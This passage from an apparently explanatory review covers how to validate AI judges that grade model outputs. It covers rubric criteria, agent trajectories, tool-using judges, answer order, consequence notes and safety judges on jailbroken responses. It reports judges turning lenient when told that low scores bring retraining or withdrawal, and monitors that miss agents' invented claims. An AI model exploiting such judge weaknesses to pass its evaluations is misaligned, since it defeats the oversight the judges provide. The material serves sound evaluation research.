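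These results do not show that the judge ignored the answers. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable. For example, far more answers will advise seeing a doctor than will name a particular drug and its starting dose. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could explain the association and make no causal claim.

A validation study can overstate a judge's accuracy when the difficulty of each criterion predicts whether responses meet it. Suppose a study has 100 easy criteria, of which the responses meet 90, and 100 hard ones, of which they meet 10. A judge that passed every easy criterion and failed every hard one, without reading any response, would have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.80. It would also give the same score to every model tested on those criteria. To detect such a judge, a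 team can have it grade two responses for each criterion, one that meets the criterion and one that does not. It would get exactly one of each pair right.

Bagaria and colleagues tested Qwen as a judge in this way. They had another model, Mistral-7B, write one answer meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. Qwen passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they kept the answer the same and reversed the criterion, Qwen's verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

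The test with reversed criteria is the less convincing of the two, because reversing a criterion should not always change the verdict. For example, an answer that mentions no dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives an incorrect dose". Bagaria and colleagues checked the generated texts by hand, but some errors probably remain. Qwen2.5-7B is also small and old, and a current judge would very likely do better. The rates are therefore weak evidence about judges in use today, but the same tests would be worth running on them.

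### When a single rubric does better

Splitting a grade into many criteria does not always help. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2026) compared five grading methods on four expert-graded benchmarks. The simplest method gave the judge one rubric and asked for a score. Its average error, as a share of the scale, was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than the baseline judges'. Breaking the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods, and optimising the prompt with software or a model did not help either.

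The benchmarks cover persuasive essays, two kinds of biology work and the detection of successful attacks on a model's safeguards. The judge has to match an expert's numerical score for the whole response. A method that grades criteria separately therefore has to combine the results, and the expert's score may not be a simple sum. For example, an essay with a brilliant argument and poor punctuation might deserve more than the average of its parts. RuVerBench's judges do not have to combine results because it has human labels for each criterion.

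Who wrote the criteria may also have contributed. RAND's materials include a prompt for generating criteria, which suggests that a model wrote at least some of the broken-down criteria. If so, the comparison changed both who wrote the criteria and how the judge applied them. Dev and colleagues suggest that a list of items may help with smaller models or tasks with many criteria, and they caution against generalizing from their findings.

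A team that needs an overall quality score should therefore try a single rubric first. Separate criteria make more sense when somebody will act on the individual verdicts, for instance by sending every reply with an invented fact to a human reviewer.

### Better verdicts and better decisions

More accurate verdicts on criteria do not necessarily lead to better decisions. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tested this by using judges to train small models on medical and scientific questions. During training, a model wrote eight responses to each question and learned from the differences in their scores. Grading each criterion in a separate call gave more accurate verdicts than grading them together in seven of eight settings. But the models trained with separate grading scored higher in only 10 of 16 comparisons, often by tiny margins.

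The form of the verdict had a clearer effect. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, scores from 0 to 10 for each criterion were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, yet training on them produced better models in seven of eight comparisons. These scores can separate two responses that both narrowly fail a criterion. True-or-false verdicts are more likely to give all eight responses to a question the same total, and the model then learns nothing from that question.

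The accuracy figures depend on labels from three stronger models, which the paper treats as correct. The paper also calculates accuracy differently for scores and for true-or-false verdicts, so the two are only roughly comparable. But the training result makes sense even if the difference in accuracy is unreliable. A team validating a judge for use in training should measure both how often it is right and how often it gives the same score to responses of different quality.

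Judges also helped select responses, and choosing the best of 40 instead of taking a single response raised the average score by 17.2 points out of 100. The final grader used the same rubric as the selecting judge, so the gain shows that the chosen responses satisfied that rubric better. If the rubric omits something important, as many model-written rubrics do, selection could favour responses that omit it too.

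### Which changes call for a new validation

A team should revalidate its judge against human labels for whole responses whenever it adds a criterion or changes who or what writes its criteria. Changing the writer includes replacing experts with a model or upgrading the model that writes the rubrics, even if the judge stays the same. Either change could make judgments of whole responses less accurate without affecting the accuracy of verdicts on individual criteria, so a test like RuVerBench could miss the problem completely.

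Making the instructions stricter or grading several criteria in one call does not change the criteria, so a paired test on responses that already have labels should be enough to check either change. The responses need to be as long as those in production, or the test may miss losses like those on coding records. Deleting a criterion or changing how many must pass takes even less work to check. If the judge graded the criteria separately, the team can recompute the overall verdicts from the stored verdicts on each criterion and compare them with its existing labels.

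When each question has its own rubric, the team needs a different kind of sample, with labelled responses to many questions. Each live question brings a new rubric, so the team is validating the process that writes the rubrics. A sample of 500 responses to ten questions would test only ten rubrics.

The labelled responses also have to include cases where revising the criteria might make verdicts worse. Asgari and colleagues checked one revised set of criteria on four of their twelve cloud systems, and no verdict changed. On the other eight systems, the same revision cut the share of correct reports that passed from 95.8% to 70.8%.

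## What else the judge sees: the question, the agent's steps and surrounding text

Besides any reference answer and rubric, a judge's prompt usually contains the question. It may also contain a record of an agent's steps, other answers to the same question, or a note about the purpose of the evaluation. Some of this is evidence, so changing it can change the correct verdict. For example, a reply that arranges a repair may be good if the customer asked for a repair and bad if they asked for a refund. The rest is context that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of two answers.

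A judge may be unable to grade correctly in production if it lacks evidence it had in the validation study. New context in production may also change its verdicts, even when it has everything it needs. The same text can be evidence for one verdict and context for another. A list of an agent's tool calls is essential for judging whether the agent followed the refund procedure, but it should not affect a judgement of whether the reply was polite.

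### The question

OpenAI's and Microsoft's sample score prompts give the judge a reference answer but not the question. In *Climate Finance Bench*, Mankour, Chafai and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of leaving out the question while choosing a judge for questions about companies' sustainability reports. People labelled 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Llama 3.1 8B then graded the same answers against reference answers, with and without the question. Its label matched the human label for 165 answers (50.0%) without the question and 179 (54.2%) with it. If correct and incomplete answers count as one category, the labels matched for 272 answers without the question and 280 with it.

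A gain of 14 matches could be real or noise, depending on how many labels changed, but Mankour and colleagues report only the totals. If 27 answers went from a mismatch to a match and 13 went the other way, chance would rarely produce such a split, but it could easily produce a split of 57 to 43.

Even a real gain of four points would not apply to judges in general, because the judge always had a reference answer. A judge can largely infer the question from a reference such as "the company aims to reach net zero by 2030", but not from "2030" alone. Without any reference, a judge that could not see the question would often be unable to tell whether an answer was right.

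The choice of model also mattered more than the question did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Mankour and colleagues tested only with the question included, matched 227 of the human labels, 48 more than Llama did with the same inputs. Teams have little reason to leave the question out, since it is usually short. If a team's production prompt omits the question, the validation study should omit it too.

### Faults that the reply does not reveal

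A judge evaluating an agent can receive only the user's request and the agent's final reply, or the steps in between as well. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured the difference on a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. A written procedure tells the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and check eligibility. If the customer is eligible, the agent must refund exactly the authorised amount. If not, it must pass the case to a person. In both cases it must also reply to the customer.

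A script handles every case correctly. A program creates each faulty run by making one change to a correct run and replaying it, so the label is exact and needs no human grader. The test set has 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each of six faults. Two judges, both using Qwen2.5 14B, graded all 400 runs. One saw only the request and reply and was asked to judge the reply, while the other saw the whole run and was asked to check each step.

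| Fault | Does the reply change? | Flagged by the reply-only judge | Flagged by the step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent fetches the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 100% |
| Agent fetches the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 100% |
| Refund without the eligibility check | No | 74% | 100% |
| Refund of the wrong amount | No | 76% | 100% |
| Agent stops early and sends a holding message | Yes | 100% | 96% |
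| Agent adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 18% |
| None (clean runs) | n/a | 33% | 0% |

The reply-only judge catches none of the refunds made without an eligibility check, though a team that saw only the 74% might conclude that it catches three quarters of them. In the first four rows, the reply is identical to the one in the clean run, so the judge receives the same prompt whether or not the fault occurred.

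Whether the judge flagged a clean run depended on the type of case. It flagged 13 of the 17 that ended in a full refund, 10 of the 17 that ended in a refund minus a restocking fee, and none of the 50 in which the refund window had closed, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. The program could insert the two refund faults only in cases where a refund was due, and the judge flagged most clean runs in those cases anyway.

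Mohammadi exposes the problem by comparing each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

For the first four faults, Δ is 0 for the reply-only judge and 1 for the step-checking judge. For invented promises, the reply-only judge's Δ is only 0.16. It flagged half of the replies with an invented promise, but it also flagged many of the same replies without the promise.

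If a fault counts as the positive class, Δ is Youden's J with the added requirement that the clean runs match the faulty ones. Without matching, the table gives a J of 0.74 − 0.33 = 0.41 for refunds made without an eligibility check, which looks like a moderate ability to detect them. This is misleading because half of the 100 clean runs are cases where this fault cannot occur, and the judge never flags those cases. A team whose good and bad examples come from different kinds of case can therefore still be misled, even if it reports specificity alongside sensitivity.

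Pairing also revealed a judge that flagged nearly everything. When told to check each step, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 clean ones, which gave a Δ of about zero. Its F1 score still looked good, at 0.85, because three quarters of the test runs were faulty.

The step-checking judge often missed invented claims in the agent's reply. Of the four invented sentences in the test, it caught a promised voucher all eight times but the other three only once in 42 runs. In one run, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although no step mentioned one. The judge approved all six steps and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. A majority vote of three verdicts did not help, because the judge usually made the same mistake all three times. A team that needs to know whether replies are truthful should test that separately, even if its judge receives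 the full record.

### What the judge sees and what it is asked

The two Qwen judges differed in their instructions as well as their inputs. Mohammadi therefore ran a second experiment that tested all four combinations of instructions and inputs, and published predictions before running it. The experiment added 41 clean runs so that every faulty run could be paired with its clean original.

| Judge sees | Instruction | Clean runs flagged | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed |
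|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 22.7% | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 15.6% | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

To detect a fault that leaves the reply unchanged, a judge needs to see the agent's steps. If it sees only the request and reply, its prompt is the same with or without the fault, so the chance of each verdict is the same too, however capable the judge is and however its instructions are worded. By contrast, a strong model can sometimes make up for a missing reference answer by working out the answer itself.

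When the judge could see the agent's steps, its instructions affected which faults it flagged. A judge that saw every step but was told to judge the reply flagged all 100 refunds that the agent had made without the eligibility check or for the wrong amount. It flagged only 32 of the 50 runs with an invented product and 6 of the 50 in which the agent fetched the order twice. It was arguably right not to flag some of the others, because its instructions were to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to. If a validation study and a production judge use different instructions, they measure different things, even when the record is the same.

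Adding the agent's steps to the prompt made no measurable difference for faults that change the reply. A team that only wants to catch unhelpful replies may not need to pay for the longer prompt.

The second experiment also included an unplanned change. The reply-only judge had the same weights, settings and prompt as before, but it ran on a newer version of the software that runs the model. Its verdict changed on 111 of the 400 runs. It had previously flagged between 34% and 76% of reply-unchanged faults, depending on the fault, but now flagged between 20% and 26%. The step-checking judge changed only 8 verdicts. The reply-only judge's verdicts may have changed more often because it had no evidence about most of the faults.

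### From injected faults to real ones

In production, most runs are probably fine, so false alarms matter more than they do in a test set where three quarters of the runs are faulty. Suppose 5% of 1,000 runs are faulty. At the rates in the first experiment, the reply-only judge would flag about 31 of the 50 faulty runs and about 314 clean ones, so only 9% of the runs it flagged would be faulty.

The step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, only about 55% of its alarms would be real. To be confident that at least 90% were real, a team would need about 730 clean runs without a false alarm, assuming the judge still caught 86% of faults.

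Injected faults also differ from the ones agents make. Each run contains a single mistake, whereas a real agent's first mistake often leads to others. The six faults are equally common by design. When the agent has refunded the wrong amount, the program keeps the original reply, which names a sum the customer did not receive. When Mohammadi had Qwen act as the agent, it stated the amount it had actually refunded in all 20 replies about refunds. A judge that reads only replies might therefore notice some wrong refunds in practice.

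Qwen handled 60 cases as the agent, and simple rules found a fault in 13, always because the agent stopped too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these 13 runs and 18 of the 47 that the rules passed. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. Youden's J was 0.46 for the reply-only judge and 0.38 for the step-checking judge, so the large advantage of checking steps disappeared. Thirteen faults are far too few to show which judge is better, and the rules cannot detect two of the six types of fault. Qwen was also judging its own work.

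The step-checking judge caught 44 of 50 injected early stops, all of which ended with the same message, "I am looking into this and will get back to you." It missed seven real ones because the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and sent a reply that read like a resolution. Injected faults are useful for testing whether a judge has the information to detect a fault, but a team needs labelled runs from its own agent to find out how many faults the judge will catch.

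### Judges that can inspect the environment

A record of steps may not show whether the work succeeded. An agent may report that it has corrected a spreadsheet, but the surest way to check is to open the spreadsheet. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests judges that can make such checks. It has 516 labelled outputs from 155 tasks involving web searches, files, databases and office documents. For all but the web searches, the researchers replay the agent's actions to restore the files or screen to their final state, and the judge can then explore them with tools.

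Tools raised the average F1 score of GPT-5 mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. But F1 doesn't count the bad work a judge correctly fails, so a judge that passed everything would score about 67 on the PowerPoint tasks, where about half the runs succeeded. The error rates are more informative, and the table gives DeepSeek's.

| Task | Good work failed, no tools | Good work failed, with tools | Bad work passed, no tools | Bad work passed, with tools |
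|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 54% | 21% | 11% | 11% |
| Word | 25% | 17% | 39% | 28% |
| Excel | 28% | 21% | 33% | 19% |
| Files | 30% | 9% | 50% | 49% |
| Databases | 11% | 6% | 70% | 57% |
| Deep search | 49% | 17% | 21% | 36% |
| Broad search | 30% | 17% | 44% | 41% |

The most consistent benefit was that the judge stopped rejecting so much good work. It still passed about half of the failed file tasks, and on deep searches it passed more bad work than before. A team that wants a judge to catch failures would be disappointed by these results, despite the higher F1 scores. (The Word figures come from only 24 runs, so they are rough.)

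Even with access to evidence, the judge did not always use it well. When DeepSeek had tools, at least three quarters of its errors in every type of task came from misreading what a tool returned or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. One task required the agent to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but the agent left one copy of each file behind. The judge found these copies and noted that a strict reading of the task required moving them, but it passed the run because it considered the agent's interpretation "defensible".

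Tools did not help every judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7 with tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 overall without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with them. Scores also depended on the software that connects the judge to its tools. With a different framework, GPT-5 mini scored 51.1 on broad searches, below its 60.8 without tools. All these models are about a year old, and current ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

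A judge that uses tools, unlike one given a fixed prompt, may find different information in a validation study than it would in production. Shi and colleagues restored each environment to its final state and left out search tasks whose answers change quickly. In production, a judge may look at a customer's account an hour after the agent did, when somebody else has changed it, or may lack permission to open it. To match production, the study has to give the judge the same tools, permissions and limit on tool calls, and run it after a similar delay.

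### Notes about consequences

Teams may also give a judge information that has no bearing on the quality of a response. For instance, they might add a note to the prompt in a release test saying that the verdict decides whether a model ships, while the validation study used a plain prompt. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a note changes verdicts. Three judges labelled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, first with a neutral system prompt and then with each of three short notes added. Each note stated either that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn, or that high-scoring models would reach millions of users.

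The effect was largest on responses that a model wrote to be subtly harmful, using prompts from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The table shows the share of these responses that each judge labelled unsafe.

| Judge | Neutral prompt | Retraining | Withdrawal | Wider deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
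| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

All nine changes were towards leniency, and the largest, 9.8 points, removed nearly a third of the judge's detections. Elsewhere the effect was much weaker. The paper's summary gives average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points, but its full results for the two safety benchmarks average only about 1.6 points (2.7 on HarmBench and about 0.5 on WildGuard). Of the 72 combinations of judge, note and type of response, 46 became more lenient, 16 became stricter and 10 did not change. On MT-Bench, the judges mostly became stricter about refusals.

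It is also unclear whether the stated consequences caused the shift. The neutral prompt was just "You are a helpful AI assistant," whereas every note also told the judge that it was taking part in an official evaluation. Gupta and colleagues expected the prospect of wide deployment to make judges stricter, but it too made them more lenient. Perhaps any mention of an evaluation would have had this effect. A note of similar length that mentioned an evaluation but no consequences would have tested this. A second run of the neutral prompt would have shown how much of the change was noise, at least for DeepSeek-R1, whose settings made its verdicts partly random.

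Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgements. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning will not reveal this bias. But their search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "permanently", which one would expect to appear occasionally in discussions of harmful advice, so the search may not have worked as intended.

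These doubts matter little to a team choosing a prompt. The notes don't help the judge decide whether a response is safe, so the simplest course is to leave them out. If they have to stay, the validation study should include them word for word.

### Other agents' answers

Removing context is harder when some of it might be useful. In a multi-agent system, several models discuss a question before one of them gives the final answer, and a judge could see the discussion too. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) measured how seeing the discussion affects a judge's rating. A model answered a question, read six statements attributed to fictitious named people, and answered again. The statements were all correct, all wrong or evenly split. Judges then rated the second answer from 1 to 5 twice, once with the six statements and once without them.

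The statements affected the answers themselves. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the average support for a chosen false claim rose from 14.2% with no statements to 32.6% when all six people endorsed it. The statements also affected the ratings of identical answers. Guerra and colleagues estimated the second effect with a model in which judge j's rating of answer i depends on

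α_j(θ_i − β_j) + γ_j d_i

Here θ is the answer's quality, β is the judge's severity and α is how strongly the judge's ratings follow quality. The last term applies only when the judge sees the statements. In that term, d is 1 if the statements are all correct, 0 if they are split and −1 if they are all wrong. The model then converts the total into a probability for each rating.

On TruthfulQA, γ was 0.637 for Mistral 7B. If Mistral had an even chance of giving an answer at least a 4, six correct statements beside it would raise that chance to about 65%, and six wrong ones would lower it to about 35%. For Qwen2.5 7B, γ was −0.008, which is close to zero. γ was negative for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini, which rated answers lower beside correct statements and higher beside wrong ones. Qwen's γ was positive on the other two benchmarks, so even the direction of the effect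 for a single judge may differ on new questions.

A judge that accepts the statements as true could produce a negative γ, even though that result looks perverse. Such a judge would overrate an answer that repeats a claim all six people got wrong, and would detect errors it had missed before when all six are right. The model cannot confirm this explanation because it does not record whether each answer agrees with the statements. If a judge cannot distinguish right from wrong statements, other people's answers serve as unchecked references.

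A team might validate a judge on final answers alone, then use it to compare a single model with a multi-agent system whose discussions the judge can read. Part of any difference in scores may then come from the judge's reaction to the discussion, which can favor either system depending on the judge. Guerra and colleagues recommend comparing ratings made with and without the discussion, and reporting each judge separately because an average can hide opposite reactions. They draw a parallel with clinical trials, where the people who assess patients often do not know which treatment each patient received. If the discussion contains facts the judge needs, a team could provide them without the names or the number who agreed.

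People can also deliberately write material to mislead a judge, and ordinary validation data will not measure how well the judge resists it.

### Answer order and stricter instructions

The order of two answers is the clearest example of context that should not affect a judge's verdict, yet swapping them can change it. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) use such changes in verdict to identify which individual verdicts a team should distrust. They had five judges compare each pair of answers in two sets under six conditions, which combined both orders with three versions of the instructions (standard, strict and evidence-first).

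They model the log-odds that judge j prefers answer A of pair i under condition c as

a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + error

Here q is the panel's shared preference between the two answers, a is how strongly the judge follows that preference, and b is how far it leans towards A regardless. The effect of the condition is split into δ, which all the judges share, and κ, the extra effect on one judge. This split is useful because adding judges to a panel tends to average out the individual effects but not the shared one. If every judge leans towards whichever answer comes first, a larger panel will lean the same way with more apparent agreement.

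For one pair from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, every judge on the panel preferred the same answer, but the human label favoured the other. The panel's vote alone gave no reason for doubt, yet the model ranked the pair among the most sensitive to a change of order. This ranking comes from the fitted effects, not from a count of how often the verdict on that pair flipped.

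Ba and colleagues combine this sensitivity with two measures of uncertainty to give each verdict a risk score without human labels. On LLMBar, a set of pairs that test instruction following, the panel's majority was wrong in 37.1% of cases overall and in 23.8% of the half with the lowest risk scores. On LLMEval², the other set they tested under all six conditions, the figures were 21.0% and 16.0%. The best simpler measures did nearly as well, with 26.5% and 17.0%, and the tests used only 83 and 40 pairs. The score can help a team decide which verdicts to send to a person, but it can't replace labels, because nearly a quarter of the lowest-risk verdicts on LLMBar were still wrong and a judge can be wrong in the same way under all six conditions.

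A stricter instruction may legitimately change the verdict, for example by making one factual mistake outweigh a better explanation, so treating it as the same kind of disturbance as a swapped answer order is questionable. Swapping two answers can never change which is better, so any effect is an error. A stricter instruction can also either raise or lower accuracy, as it did on RuVerBench. Averaging over strict and standard instructions would produce verdicts that follow neither standard. The team has to decide which standard it wants, write it into the prompt, and collect its human labels under the same instruction.

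## Which responses the judge is tested on

A judge's error rates can change with the responses it grades, even when the prompt is identical. Compared with the responses in the study, production responses may come from a newer model, cover a different subject, or include more hard cases.

### Hard questions and strong models

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured two of these effects separately: question difficulty and the strength of the model being graded. Fifteen models answered questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and the same models then judged the answers without a reference. Each question's difficulty was rated by how often the models solved it. On easier questions, the judges accepted more of the correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. When the answers came from stronger models, the judges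 caught a smaller share of the wrong ones and accepted only slightly more of the correct ones.

In that study, sensitivity depended mainly on how difficult the questions were, and specificity on which model had written the answers. This matters when a team upgrades its chatbot. Suppose the old model gets 20% of questions wrong and the judge catches 70% of those errors, so 6% of all responses are undetected errors. The new model gets only 10% wrong, but the judge catches half of those errors. The upgrade halves the errors but reduces the undetected ones only from 6% to 5% of all responses. The strongest model Zhou and colleagues tested was GPT-4o, so the size of the effect may differ for current judges.

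*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written for recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians labelled each of the 1,860 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score steps, had scored 78.3 on an older benchmark for finding the first mistake in a solution, but it scored 37.3 on the new one. The newer responses explain only part of the drop, because the problems were also harder and mostly open-ended, and the mathematicians failed any step that lacked proper support.

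Weak judges in this test accepted nearly every step. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it passed about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the incorrect ones. GPT-5 did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5%.

Changing only the proportion of hard cases can also change the headline figure. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models grade 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They gave the models the reference answers and ran each model with six combinations of prompt and reasoning effort, for 60 set-ups in total. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but it was only about 62% to 66% on the 47 answers where fewer than 90% of the set-ups agreed. If such answers made up half of the set instead of 8%, the same judges would average about 82%.

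Even the high figure for the other 553 answers is partly due to how they were labelled. Where at least 90% of the set-ups agreed, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the correct label, so a mistake that all 60 set-ups made would count as 60 correct verdicts.

### Judges trained on older models' answers

Some teams train a model to act as a judge, using data from the models that exist at the time. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested what happens to these judges when newer models arrive. They divided the models that wrote the answers into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger one. Each test item paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model to a mathematics problem. The judge saw the pair in both orders and had to pick the right answer each time. Guessing at random, independently for each order, would succeed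 25% of the time.

The table gives results on problems that were not in the judges' training data. The trained judges come from the recipe that combined two training methods.

| Judge | Trained on | Older models' answers | Newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Nothing extra | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Older answers | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Newer answers | 57.6% | 59.3% |
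| Ministral 8B | Nothing extra | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| Ministral 8B | Older answers | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Ministral 8B | Newer answers | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Nothing extra | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Older answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Newer answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Across all three recipes, judges trained on older answers lost between 0.9 and 6.2 points when they graded newer ones. Judges with no extra training also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, which suggests that outdated training data doesn't explain the whole loss. Both sets of answers were to the same problems, so the newer models' wrong answers were probably harder to tell from right ones, as Zhou and colleagues found.

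The retraining results are better evidence that the data was out of date. On the newer answers, judges trained on newer data beat those trained on older data in all nine comparisons, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On the older answers, any loss was small, with differences ranging from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1.

How much a judge's performance drops on newer answers also depends on the subject. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that rely more on knowledge, judges trained on older answers lost at most 1.8 points on newer ones. All the models in the study are small or old by current standards, so a team can't use these figures to predict how quickly its own judge will go out of date.

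Trained judges sometimes lost more accuracy on new questions than on answers from new models. Mistral Small, trained on newer answers, scored 81.3% on fresh answers to problems from its training set but 71.1% on answers to unfamiliar problems. Without the training, it scored almost the same on both sets (37.7% and 38.0%), so the unfamiliar problems were no harder. A team validating a trained judge should therefore hold back whole questions, because holding back only some of the responses to each question would have overstated this judge's accuracy on new questions by about ten points.

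### Responses that another judge selected

The near-chance results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* depend heavily on how the researchers chose the responses. They sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, using five attack methods that can produce unusual text, and obtained human labels for 6,642 responses. They compared the labels with the verdicts of four specialised safety judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3.

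Accuracy varied with the model that wrote the response. When the harmful request was unmodified, the HarmBench classifier was right on as few as 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses, compared with 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the threshold for a harmful verdict would not have made the judges accurate. Given one harmful and one harmless response from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge gave the harmful one the higher score between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

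However, people labelled only responses that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already classified as harmful. Most attempts fail, and one method makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so labelling a random sample would have used nearly the whole budget on obvious refusals. But the selection removed the responses that are easiest for judges to classify as harmless. StrongREJECT had misclassified every harmless response in the sample, and other judges may well make the same mistakes.

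Testing a judge only on responses that another judge has flagged can greatly understate how often it clears harmless responses. In an invented example, 9,500 of 10,000 responses are harmless, and the filtering judge wrongly flags 500 of the harmless ones. A second judge correctly clears half of those 500 and 99% of the other 9,000. A test limited to flagged responses would show it clearing 50% of the harmless ones, although it clears 96% of all harmless responses.

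The selection could also make the judges look better than they are. The harmful responses in the sample were obvious enough for StrongREJECT to catch, and nobody labelled those it missed. The study therefore cannot show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT cleared, or whether the other four judges would have caught them. Labelling a small random sample of the cleared responses would have helped to estimate the number missed. If people had checked 300 and found none harmful, the share of harmful responses among all those cleared would very probably be below about 1%. Out of 100,000 cleared responses, up to about 1,000 could still be harmful.

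The main test used 2,746 of the labelled responses, balanced between harmful and harmless. The results are good evidence that these judges struggled with this difficult selection, but they are not an estimate of the judges' accuracy on all the outputs of attacked models.

Unusual text was probably not the only problem either. For Llama 3.1 8B, responses to unmodified requests were among the hardest to judge, even though nothing in those requests would distort the output. The filtering may explain part of this, but the study has no unfiltered sample to compare with.

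The paper's figures for the mix of labels are also inconsistent. It lists 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of the combined 6,642, so the percentages appear to be swapped. The researchers report fewer responses at each higher level of harmfulness, which supports the counts.

If the counts are right, people disagreed with StrongREJECT about 78% of the responses it had flagged in this sample. That supports another of the paper's conclusions, that automated judges exaggerate how often attacks succeed. Standard practice counts an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of its outputs. With thousands of attempts per request, even a judge with a low false-alarm rate will produce false successes. (Correcting reported scores for such errors is a separate problem, especially when the error rates differ between models.)

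The researchers' proposed remedy is a benchmark of the 41 requests whose responses the judges graded most accurately. Selecting these requests raised average accuracy to 70%, which should make comparisons between attacks more dependable. But a team that validated a safety judge on these requests would overestimate its accuracy on the full range.

### What benchmark results predict

Many teams choose a judge from public benchmark results. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, and collected about 541,000 judgments. RewardBench has pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The table gives kappa, with each judge's rank out of 21 in brackets.

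| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |

According to the paper's summary, judges moved by up to 14 places between benchmarks, but its full rankings show Llama 3.3 70B falling 15. Both numbers overstate the instability, because small differences in kappa on MT-Bench produce large differences in rank. All 21 judges had a kappa between 0.376 and 0.511, and Llama's was only 0.024 higher than the twelfth-placed judge's.

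Llama was almost as good as Claude Opus 4.6 at predicting the human preferences in MT-Bench, but its kappa was 0.59 lower on JudgeBench, where the task is to find the correct answer. A team that chose Llama for its MT-Bench result and used it to check facts would have made a serious mistake. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' reasoning where they could, so judges that reason before answering might rank differently.

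They propose a minimum protocol for validating a judge before deployment:

1. Report kappa, or another statistic that corrects for chance, as the main result.
2. Present each pair in both orders and measure the preference for one position.
3. Repeat the verdicts in at least three independent runs.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If the repeated verdicts agree almost perfectly, check that position bias is low before calling the judge reliable.

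The last step would have caught Qwen 3 8B, which had the most consistent verdicts in the study and also the strongest position bias. But no step uses the team's own responses, so a judge could pass the whole protocol without the team learning how it grades the responses it will be used on in production. The protocol is better suited to eliminating bad judges before a team pays for labels.

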